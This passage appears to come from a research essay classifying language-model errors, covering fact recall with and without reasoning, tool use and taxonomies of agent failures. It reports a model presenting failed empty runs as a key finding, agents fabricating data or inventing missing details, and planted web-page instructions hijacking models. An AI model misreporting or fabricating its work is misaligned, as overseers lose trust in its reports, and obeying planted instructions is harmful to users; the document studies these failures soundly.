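| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

One study tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from the very small Gemma3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but with reasoning off they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning on, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded.

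Recall failed most often on rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. But it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded and only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts on direct questions and 74 percent on reversed ones. When the models chose from four possible answers instead, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognize answers they couldn't produce.

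Failures to recall rare facts and answer reversed questions look a lot like James Reason's account of human memory, in which people fall back on whatever is frequent and whatever resembles the cue. The model has seen a rare fact few times, and a reversed question doesn't resemble the sentence it learned from. Reasoning also helped most in these cases, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts, compared with 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reversed questions, compared with 12 on direct ones.

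It is less obvious why writing out reasoning should help with a question that needs no working out. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, much as a person with a name on the tip of the tongue thinks about related things until the name comes. Reasoning could also help by making answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck, but that would make models less consistently right, and the models trained to reason became more so with reasoning on. They could also have inferred the answer from other facts, though questions like the one about Oasis leave little to infer.

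The definitions of "encoded" and "known" make the gap between storing and recalling look wider than it is. A fact is encoded if the model passes either of two prompts, but known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each prompt independently, it would "encode" 99 percent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but "know" only 66 percent (0.9⁴), even though it did equally well on every prompt. In practice the passes are far from independent, and a gap remains under a less strict test, since GPT-5 still missed about 17 percent of its encoded facts on direct questions alone.

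Some of the recoveries must also be due to chance. If a model answers one of the four questions correctly half the time and the other three reliably, a rerun has a 36 percent chance of classifying that fact as "known", with or without reasoning. Encoded facts are probably near this borderline more often than unencoded ones, so chance would inflate their recovery rate of 40 to 65 percent more than the 5 to 20 percent rate for unencoded facts. Comparing two runs without reasoning would show the size of this effect.

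Asking for the fact alone is a weaker test than it seemed. If the model fails with reasoning off, the tester should ask again with reasoning on, and then with some of the surrounding text. If the model still fails, it probably has not stored the fact, and someone has to supply it.

### Why direct answers don't measure knowledge

These results undermine a popular way of separating knowledge from reasoning. In their comparison of fifteen models with reasoning on and off, Yang and colleagues defined

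knowledge = accuracy with reasoning off

reasoning = accuracy with reasoning on − accuracy with reasoning off

The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested could access 10 to 20 percent of the facts only with reasoning on, although the questions involve almost no reasoning. The formula is based on the idea that a model giving an immediate answer can only retrieve what it has learned, so anything it gains by writing must come from reasoning. It would therefore count all of these facts as reasoning ability, and would put the models' knowledge at around 70 percent of the facts when they had stored nearly all of them.

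The formula fails in the other direction on calculations. A model may know how to multiply and still get 347 × 86 wrong when it can't write out the partial products, and the formula would classify this error as missing knowledge. The formula also counts lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test as knowledge.

Yang and colleagues also assume that a reasoning run starts with the direct run's answer and then adjusts it. But the two runs are separate, so the reasoning run may start with a different answer or with none. Accuracy with reasoning off is a good baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning, but it doesn't measure knowledge.

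### Gains in mathematics and losses in political science

Yang and colleagues used this split to explain why reasoning helps in some subjects and hurts in others. They grouped the MMLU exam questions into 13 subjects, and the next table shows six of them. The figures show how many percentage points accuracy changes with reasoning turned on. The second column, calculated from their results, leaves out the three smallest models (Qwen 1.5B, LLaMA 1B and Gemma 2B).

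| Subject | All 15 models | Without the three smallest | Qwen 32B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 | +21.0 | +13.9 | +22.7 |
| Physics | +11.5 | +12.6 | +8.8 | +16.9 |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.1 | +4.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | +0.4 | −2.3 | +10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | +4.1 |
| Political science | −3.0 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

One explanation is that models make errors in subjects like history because they lack the relevant knowledge. Reasoning can't supply that knowledge, so it only adds noise. Errors in mathematics would instead come from answering too quickly, which reasoning fixes.

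The gain in mathematics is large and appears in every model. The losses are much less consistent. The three smallest models account for more than half of the total loss in political science, and without them the average change in law becomes slightly positive. QwQ 32B, which Alibaba trained specifically to reason, gained 10.5 points in law and 4.1 in history, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size lost about 2 points in each. QwQ's gains suggest that reasoning can help in subjects that depend on knowledge. They could come from better retrieval or, in law, from better legal argument, since many law questions require applying a rule to a case.

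Differences in starting accuracy could produce a similar pattern even if reasoning worked equally well in every subject. At its overall correction and overthinking rates, Qwen 7B would gain about 15 points in a subject where it started at 45 percent accuracy and lose about 4 points in one where it started at 85 percent. Accuracy in mathematics probably starts low because a model answering with a single letter has no room to calculate. The correction and overthinking rates must also vary by subject, but the averages alone aren't enough to determine how much of the difference comes from missing knowledge.

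### Guessing when the fact is out of reach

When a model can't retrieve a fact, it can admit this or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by an independent company, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models differ widely on this measure. At high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4 percent of the questions it didn't get right and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11 percent. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra on 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

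A model can reach a low rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it knows little. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 percent, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B, run without reasoning.

The test's net score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent of the questions right, the highest of any model, but its net score was 46, so it got about 22 percent wrong. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore roughly 70 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11 percent, so it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Although Fable got more questions right, Carbon is the better choice for anyone who can't check the answers, because it gave far fewer wrong ones.

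Developers can change the guessing rate without changing much else. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that guessing had fallen from 92 to 51 percent at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. (The test dropped its easiest questions in October, so the 51 percent isn't strictly comparable with the 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.)

More reasoning seems to make little difference once a model is already reasoning hard. Fable 5.1 scored 67 percent at its second-highest effort setting and 68 percent at its highest. In an older snapshot from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 scored 56 and 57 percent at two neighboring settings. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at the lower of two settings and 43 at the higher. Perhaps a model finds most of the facts it can retrieve fairly early. But these comparisons all start from a high setting, so they don't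 show how turning reasoning on affects recall. They also don't separate out guessing.

Reasoning could make guessing worse in some respects. Calderon and colleagues found that models sometimes reached a right answer about a fact they hadn't encoded, presumably by inference or an educated guess, and they warn that relying on this may encourage hallucinations. Readers also have more trouble recognizing a guess when it comes with a page of argument.

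### Problems with no clear method

Researchers seldom test directly for knowledge-based mistakes. They more often study ill-structured problems, which have unclear goals or several acceptable solutions.

The largest study of this kind is *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025). It lists 28 elements of human reasoning, such as choosing a strategy, working backward from the goal, and noticing what one doesn't know. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to mark where these elements appeared in about 170,000 reasoning traces from 16 text models, as well as in about 23,000 traces about sounds and images. They sorted the problems on a scale from logic puzzles and algorithms to design tasks and dilemmas.

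As the problems became less structured, the models used a narrower range of strategies. They mostly worked forward from the given information one step at a time, although traces with more varied strategies succeeded more often. People who thought aloud used more abstraction than the models did.

The human data in this comparison are limited to 54 recordings from 18 people, who were allowed to search the web and take notes. Kargupta and colleagues offer the recordings only as "qualitative reference points". They can illustrate how people reason, but they can't establish that models differ from people most on ill-structured problems.

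The measure of success is also doubtful for the problems where it matters most, those without a checkable answer. A response to one of these counted as correct if GPT-4o judged that it held up against a response written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy on dilemmas ranged from 3.3 percent for one model to 99.1 percent for another. The grading seems a likelier explanation for this range than differences in the models' ability to handle dilemmas.

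Giving the models guidance based on successful traces produced a more useful result. For a diagnosis problem, the guidance was to choose an approach first, then consider what kinds of things could be wrong, and then connect causes to effects. This improved performance on ill-structured problems by 66.7 percent in the best case and left it about the same on well-structured ones. The guidance contained no facts about the particular problem, so at least some of the models had a workable method but didn't use it until prompted.

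This resembles the failure to recall stored facts, but it involves methods instead. It also makes errors harder to classify. If a model fails on a problem but succeeds after a general hint about how to approach it, the error looks more like a failure to apply a good rule than a knowledge-based mistake. A tester could try such a hint before supplying a complete formula, as in the test of Model D's group offer.

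### Research tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could carry out. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

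GPT-6 Astra made an error that would be familiar to anyone who has compared reasoning budgets. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. Setting the limit too low could have been a slip. The more serious error was not asking whether the experiment was at fault, and no step in the plan would have prompted it to ask. Reason expected mistakes of this kind to be hard to detect.

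Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general capabilities index, met the employee standard. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concluded from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

Epoch's scores combine every kind of error, and Epoch didn't run the models with reasoning off, so the scores can't show what reasoning contributed. They do suggest that slips are no longer the main obstacle for the best models. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the same shift on a test of long office projects, where the failures at basic execution came from the weaker models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also writes that the remaining weaknesses are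 "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", but that is an impression from using one model, and the guessing rates above are not negligible.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean for a model

In the same year, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with helping to solve some of them. These problems had no published solutions, so the model can't have memorized one. It seems odd that a model that could help solve such problems failed to detect that its token limit was too low.

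The oddity mostly disappears if a problem can be unfamiliar in some respects and familiar in others. An open problem in mathematics has an unknown answer, but its goal is exact, and much of what the solver needs may be spread through the published literature. A model can also check a proof as it goes and discard the attempts that fail. By contrast, models have read a great many research articles, but the goal of writing one is vague, and the task provides no check on whether the model has emphasized the right finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

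Rasmussen's knowledge level applies when no rule is available, which is different from having an unknown answer or a vague goal. His electricians still had a clear goal and an ordinary kind of fault to find when they had no more rules to apply. A dilemma about a medical controversy may be badly structured, but the model may have learned from thousands of documents in which people argue about it.

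One practical way to find unfamiliar material is to look for something that appeared after a model's training data was collected, since the model can't have read it. For example, a tester could choose a problem that researchers solved only after that date. The training data of later models may include the published solution, so the tester would have to keep finding new problems.

Another option is to test models in invented environments, such as ARC-AGI-3's game-like worlds, whose rules the player has to discover. On OpenAI's page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. This counts against any claim that models can't handle new situations, but the model may have learned general habits for exploring games, as an experienced player would.

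A tester cannot be certain that a problem is wholly new to a model, so it makes more sense to measure how far it is from familiar material. Calderon and colleagues did this for facts by moving from the original article to a reworded question and then to a reversed one. For a problem, the tester could begin with a standard version, then change the setting, then rule out the usual method, and see where the model starts to fail.

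Turning reasoning off is a poor way to study open mathematical problems, which are at the far end of that range. The answer to such a problem is a proof, and a model that writes out a proof externalizes at least some of its reasoning even with reasoning turned off. A fairer comparison would keep reasoning on and vary how much reasoning the model can do or how much guidance it gets.

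## How tools change the errors

Researchers can also leave a model's reasoning on and vary the tools it can use. A Python interpreter does some of the work the model would otherwise do in its own text, and does it without slips. The model still does the rest, and each call adds steps that a model without tools doesn't take.

### What the interpreter does

If a model answers the theater's refund questions by writing short programs, it still decides what to calculate, as it would with a calculator. Only the code execution happens outside the model.

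That corrects Model A, which used the right method but sometimes wrote £62 instead of £63. It doesn't correct Model B, which refunds sale tickets as if they were full-price ones. Model B's program multiplies 84 by 0.75, and the interpreter correctly returns £63. As the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an interpreter runs a wrong program just as it runs a right one, so it doesn't catch errors in turning the problem into code.

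### From program-aided prompting to a three-way comparison

The method goes back to two papers from November 2022. *PAL* (2022), short for "program-aided language models", addressed the logical and arithmetic mistakes that models often made even after breaking a problem down correctly. Many of these would count as slips. PAL has the model write its reasoning steps as a program and leaves the solving to an interpreter. On 13 reasoning tasks, this was more accurate than using much larger models. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) similarly separated computation from reasoning. It beat chain-of-thought prompting by an average of about 12 percent across five sets of math word problems and three of financial questions.

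*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) also separated planning from execution to study what written reasoning improves. It defined planning as extracting the variables from a question and stating how they relate, and execution as working through that plan to an answer. Either the model or an external solver can execute the same plan. Much of the gain from writing out steps came from better execution, but the solver executed plans better still, so written reasoning on such problems is partly a less reliable substitute for a tool.

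Comparing written reasoning with tool use has a confound: a model that uses an interpreter also writes code instead of prose, and code may be a better format for working things out. To separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, added a condition in which the model writes a program and then works through it in text without running it. They gave six models 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and graph algorithms, three times each.

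| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 17.2% |
| Writing a program and simulating it in text | 17.4% |
| Running the same program in Python | 48.8% |

Writing code made no measurable difference, but running it added 31 points. The last two conditions use the same program, so their results can go into the same four cells as reasoning-off and reasoning-on runs. Running the program turned 33.1 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 1.6 percent from right to wrong, for a correction rate of 40 percent. About 51 percent of answers were wrong even when Python ran the programs, so nearly all of those errors must be in the programs themselves. The six models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models would presumably write better programs.

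*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested whether tools also help by letting a model review its work. After each of two reasoning models had solved a step with code, the researchers left the program and its output in the conversation but told the model it could no longer run code. Accuracy stayed at or below 0.4 percent, however often the model revised its answer. On a deeper version of the task, one tool call was often enough for the larger model, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and fixing its code.

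### Reasoning models with and without tools

The size of the gain from tools depends on how much of the problem is execution. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models on combinatorial problems with and without Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, from 18.5 to 70.5 percent. Models that could write a problem in a form a solver accepts gained sharply, some others gained little, and the ranking changed.

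*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen because code is useful but not sufficient for solving them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
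| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 |

With an interpreter, the average rose from 37.8 to 43.3 percent, but o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than four fifths of the total gain. For most of the other models, the interpreter made little difference on problems they could not set up.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the errors in the solutions. With code, arithmetic errors became rarer, while errors of logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common in nearly every model. The comparison covers only solutions that ended in the right answer, so the apparent shift from slips to mistakes describes gaps in the argument rather than causes of failure. For example, a model might search numerically for a minimum and report the smallest value it finds, without proving that no smaller one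 exists. This omission is a serious fault in a proof but does no harm if the user only wants the number.

The judge preferred the reasoning without tools for some models, but it preferred the solutions with code for Claude Opus 4 and, by a small margin, for o4-mini, the two models that gained the most accuracy. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat the results of code only as hints improved its reasoning in the judge's view, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0 to 25.1 percent, almost to its level without code.

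Other studies examine the errors behind wrong answers more directly. In *Parrot* (2025), the main errors in written reasoning were misunderstandings of the question, calculation errors and inconsistent logic. When the model reasoned in programs, the main errors were faulty reasoning and wrongly defined variables, and calculation errors were no longer among them. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) examined a model without tools on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four. A calculator would therefore leave more errors uncorrected on the four-number puzzles.

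A calculation tool may not fix a failure that looks like a pure calculation error. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) asked models to predict what programs would output, then gave the models a tool for the calculations. The tool fixed 58 percent of the failures labeled as computation errors. Some of the remaining failures also contained a higher-level error, such as following the wrong branch of the program, so correcting the calculation alone was not enough.

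### What each call adds

To benefit from tools, a model has to choose a suitable one. *BeyondBench* tested GPT-5 separately with a calculator, a code interpreter and web search. The calculator was the best tool for geometric sequences, where it raised the score by 24 percent. On a comparison task, the calculator raised accuracy only from 92.4 to 92.8 percent, while the code interpreter raised it to 97.2 percent.

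A model can also use the right tool in the wrong way. Python can serve as a calculator for one step or run a whole algorithm, and *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) found that models often picked the approach that didn't suit the problem. In its examples, switching to the other approach solved the problem, so the error resembles a rule misapplication. Models seem to have strong habits in how they use Python. In *MathConstraint*, Claude Sonnet used brute-force loops in 60 percent of its Python calls, while Grok 4.20 used the dedicated constraint solver z3 in 44 percent. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* found that such solvers improved on long written reasoning only when a problem required little implicit reasoning.

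Search can prevent errors caused by missing facts, as an interpreter can prevent errors in arithmetic. Model C, which had never seen the theater's refund terms, could look them up. But it might just as easily find last year's terms or those of another theater with the same name, and the experiments with misleading notes suggest that reasoning won't reliably lead it to reject them. Some pages also contain instructions planted for the model to follow. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a test in which such attacks succeeded against GPT-4 about 24 percent of the time, and about 47 percent with a stronger attack.

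*Beyond the Leaderboard* describes seven common errors in models' tool calls: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, badly formatted output, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. When a user leaves out a detail that the tool requires, models tend to make one up instead of asking, and the resulting call looks normal.

### Failed runs

An agent may make dozens of calls in a row, so one failed run can contain many errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* is a synthesis of 27 papers on such failures, published between 2023 and 2026. Albayaydh and colleagues grouped more than 60 named types of error into six clusters:

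- errors in calling tools
- failures to plan under several constraints at once
- declining performance on long tasks
- poor coordination between agents
- safety and security failures
- benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to measure

The last cluster is about the tests rather than the agents. Some clusters are defined by where an error occurs and others by the kind of error, so a slip could appear in almost any of them.

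The most useful finding for classifying errors is that models can handle single steps well and still fail at the whole task. Leading models are good at choosing one function and filling in its arguments, but much worse at keeping track of a situation over several turns or deciding whether to call a tool at all. On a travel-planning test, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6 percent of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10 percent, and adding external checking programs raised the best result to about 65 percent.

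Albayaydh and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 21,000 agent runs in which higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. Many of the figures in the synthesis come from models several generations old, so the types of failure are probably a better guide to current agents than the failure rates.

#### AgentRx and the failure that decides the outcome

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, looked for the critical failure in each of 170 failed runs. Annotators marked every failure in a run, then picked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. In one run, the agent couldn't open a document with its web browser, and an earlier dataset had labeled that step as the cause of the run's failure. But the agent recovered by switching to a file reader. It downloaded the document, then tried to open it at a location that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues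 count this later error as the critical failure.

Annotators can use a checklist of yes-or-no questions to choose among nine categories. To identify a misread tool result, they check whether the agent had received a relevant output, whether it drew a specific conclusion from that output, and whether the conclusion contradicts the output, omits a crucial part of it or contains a clear logical error. Three annotators labeled 30 of the runs independently, with an average kappa of 0.89. That is much higher than the agreement on most detailed schemes for reasoning traces, perhaps because a log of calls and results requires less interpretation.

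The next table pools the results. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages. They add up to 169 because the percentages for one group of runs leave one run unaccounted for.

| Critical failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Misreading a tool's output | 52 |
| Departing from instructions or a correct plan | 41 |
| Proceeding without information the user hadn't given | 21 |
| Inventing, altering or omitting information | 17 |
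| Misunderstanding the user's goal | 13 |
| Access blocked by a safety rule or website | 10 |
| Connection or system failure | 8 |
| No tool available for the request | 6 |
| Malformed call | 1 |

The mix of errors depends heavily on the task. Missing information from the user caused a third of the failures in retail customer service but none in open-ended work with websites and files, where blocked access caused a fifth of failures.

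Only one run failed because of a malformed call, but agents may write them more often than this suggests. Unlike a misread result, a malformed call usually produces an error message, so the agent can correct it and continue, and the call doesn't count as the critical failure. Allwood's participants left few execution errors in their finished work for much the same reason.

Finding the critical failure takes a person more than 20 minutes per run on average. Barke and colleagues' automated system checks each step against rules derived from the tools, the instructions and the run itself. With this system, GPT-5 found the right step in about 43 percent of the retail runs and the right category in 47 percent, compared with 30 and 31 percent without it.

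#### Understanding, approach and execution

The closest match to the human scheme comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on long professional tasks from 55 fields. The best agent in the main comparison fully completed 24 percent of the tasks. To explain the failures, the researchers sorted the failed runs of one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

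In an "execution" failure, the agent chose a sound approach but implemented it incorrectly, which is nearly Reason's definition of a slip. In an "approach" failure, the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan, which is a mistake in Reason's terms. In an "understanding" failure, the agent lacked knowledge or fabricated something.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approach (47%) | Wrong strategy | 30% |
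| | Stopped early or left work incomplete | 17% |
| Understanding (31%) | Lack of domain knowledge | 25% |
| | Fabricated data or results | 6% |
| Execution (22%) | Output in the wrong format | 10% |
| | Bug in the implementation | 8% |
| | Failure in using a graphical interface | 4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge, not execution, is the dominant bottleneck. The small share of execution failures supports their claim about execution. But lack of domain knowledge accounts for only a quarter of the failures, and the largest group is defined as runs in which the agent understood the field.

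The boundary between the two groups is also doubtful. Under the instructions, an error counts as a domain knowledge error if an expert would have avoided it. But experts avoid errors through judgment as well as facts, so this category probably includes misapplied rules and knowledge-based mistakes along with missing facts. A language model assigned the labels from summaries written by another model, and Sun and colleagues report no check against human labels.

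### Sorting the failures by the human categories

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a third scheme, with ten types of failure in reasoning, control flow and action. The table shows where the categories of all three schemes would go. "Part" means that only some of the errors in a category belong there.

| Human category | Barke and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
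|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | Departing from a plan (part), misreading output (part), malformed call (part) | Implementation bug (part), wrong output format (part) | Overlooking earlier information, action that contradicts the reasoning, incorrect call (part) |
| Rule misapplication | Misreading output (part) | Wrong strategy (part), lack of domain knowledge (part) | Using irrelevant or misleading context (part) |
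| Knowledge-based mistake | – | Wrong strategy (part), lack of domain knowledge (part) | – |
| Missing fact | Information the user hadn't given, invented information (part) | Lack of domain knowledge (part), fabrication (part) | Insufficient context |
| Fault of the tool or its surroundings | System failure, blocked access, no available tool | Interface failure (part) | Failure while running a tool (part) |
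| No clear place | Misunderstanding the user's goal | Stopping early | Stopping early, failing to stop, repeating steps |

None of the three schemes has a separate category for knowledge-based mistakes. To identify one, a labeler would have to know that no familiar rule covered the situation, and a log of tool calls doesn't include that information.

The categories in the last row describe what the agent did but not why. An agent that stops early may have forgotten the remaining steps or wrongly judged the work complete. It may also have knowingly skipped the steps, which would be a violation. One run in *Agents' Last Exam* required the agent to inspect nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had marked each one better. The agent examined a few images in detail, then decided the rest from coordinates and rules of thumb. It produced all the required files and scored 0.33 out of 1.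 A labeler can't classify this error without knowing whether the agent had lost track of the instruction or was taking a shortcut.

Fabrication is hard to classify for a different reason. An agent may invent a value because it lacks a fact, but a better agent lacking the same fact would ask for it or search for it. A label that records only the missing fact leaves out the agent's decision to guess.

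Tool faults need their own category because the model may have made no error. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults in the software that surrounds agents. The most common causes were data in the wrong form for another component (28 percent) and changes in other software the system relied on (22 percent). Weak error handling and limited logging often hid the cause, so a labeler who sees only the conversation could easily blame the model.

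These overlaps make it impossible to convert the published distributions into counts of slips and mistakes. In Barke and colleagues' data, misread outputs and departures from the plan make up 93 of the 170 runs, and each category can contain several types of human error. Getting those counts would require testing the individual runs.

### A booking that seems not to exist

A customer tells a theater that they bought a full-price ticket on 4 March 2026 and asks for a refund. The model plans to find the booking, check the ticket type and apply the refund terms. The booking system expects the day before the month, but the model enters the date as 03/04/2026. The system searches for bookings made on 3 April and returns an empty list, so the model tells the customer that no booking exists.

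| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the booking, then work out the refund | Correct |
| Call | Writes 4 March with the month first | Slip, if the model knew the format |
| Tool | Searches 3 April and returns an empty list | Correct |
| Conclusion | Decides that the customer has no booking | Rule misapplication |

When a model sends a tool a date in the wrong format, the label for the error depends on what information the model had. If the tool's description gives the format and the model usually follows it, the error is a slip, probably caused by a tendency to write dates the American way. If the description doesn't mention a format, the model lacked a fact and used a familiar convention. To distinguish the two cases, a tester can ask the model which format the tool expects, add the format to the prompt and repeat the call.

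The conclusion is a separate error. An empty result usually means there is no record, but only if the search used the right details. The list showed only that nobody with this customer's details had booked on 3 April. A model that checked whether the search details were right could have noticed the date or searched again by name.

The slip was hard to notice because 03/04/2026 is a valid date in both formats. If the customer had bought the ticket on 25 March, the model would have written 03/25/2026, and the system would have rejected it because there is no month 25. The model would probably then have corrected the call. The same slip can therefore be harmless or decisive depending on the feedback it produces, as Norman's account of error detection would predict.

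The three schemes could label this run differently. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, it is an execution failure, because the approach was sound. Under the *AGENTRX* checklist, the call was not malformed, because the system reported no error. If the critical failure is the earliest one from which the agent never recovered, it is the wrong date, which fits best under altered information. But Barke and colleagues also call the critical failure "unrecoverable", and the agent could still have recovered when the empty list came back, which would make the misread result the critical failure. Bi and colleagues choose the failure whose later effects best explain the outcome, which could be either error. A labeler should record both errors, because correcting the date would have produced the right refund, and questioning the empty list would also have caught other causes of a failed search.

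One of those causes is the tool itself. The model might have sent the correct date, and the software might then have swapped the day and month before searching. Shah and colleagues found that wrong time values in agent software typically came from bad date conversions. The model would have received the same empty list and given the customer the same answer, so an investigator would need the booking system's log to find out which date the system had searched.

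## Using the classification to design evaluations

An investigator with the right log can find out what went wrong with a single booking, but an evaluator usually has hundreds of wrong answers and must decide which model to use or how to improve one. Accuracy is little help in improving a model, and it can mislead a buyer choosing between two.

### Equal scores, different errors

Suppose two models each answer 880 of 1,000 refund questions correctly. Suppose also that 100 of the questions concern sale tickets, and that all the rule misapplications occur on those.

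| Type of error | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 80 | 15 |
| Rule misapplications | 20 | 75 |
| Missing facts | 10 | 20 |
| Knowledge-based mistakes | 5 | 5 |
| Undetermined | 5 | 5 |
| All errors | 120 | 120 |

If a calculator removed every slip, Model E would have 40 errors left and Model F would have 105. Model F would gain more from a step that checks the ticket type before calculating.

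The two models also carry different risks. Most of Model E's errors are scattered and cost a pound or two. Model F wrongly refunds three out of four sale tickets, and a customer who notices can repeat the request. If half the questions concerned sale tickets during a promotion, the same error rates would lower Model E's accuracy to 80 percent and Model F's to 58 percent.

An evaluator who wants to see this difference has to write a group of questions for each type of error, modeled on the earlier behavioral tests. The evaluator can then report results for each group separately and weight each group by how often its questions will come up in use.

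Current models differ in their mix of errors. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, found that hallucinations made up a smaller share of GPT-5.6's errors than of the other three models' errors, while omissions and formatting errors made up a larger share. Nearly half of Gemini's errors were ambiguous framing. These are shares of each model's own errors, so they don't measure how often a user would encounter each kind.

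### Categories drawn from the errors

Evaluators can derive categories from model errors instead of starting with the human ones. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) did this in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, using the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets that covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, code and tool calls. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the resulting list of categories.

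For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the question, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and writes a short label in its own words for the first major error. A model then reads these labels in batches, proposes categories, revises them as more batches arrive, and assigns each label to a category. It can repeat this within a category to get subcategories.

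Ashury-Tahan and colleagues derived 17 categories from a sample of roughly 7,000 failures, about a tenth of the total. The table shows six of the categories. Its last column is an interpretation and not part of ErrorAtlas.

| ErrorAtlas category | Share of errors | Possible human categories |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | Lapse, or a misunderstood request |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | Rule misapplication, or no clear place |
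| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | Rule misapplication or knowledge-based mistake |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | Missing fact or slip |
| Computation error | 8.5% | Slip or rule misapplication |
| Factual error | 5.7% | Missing fact |

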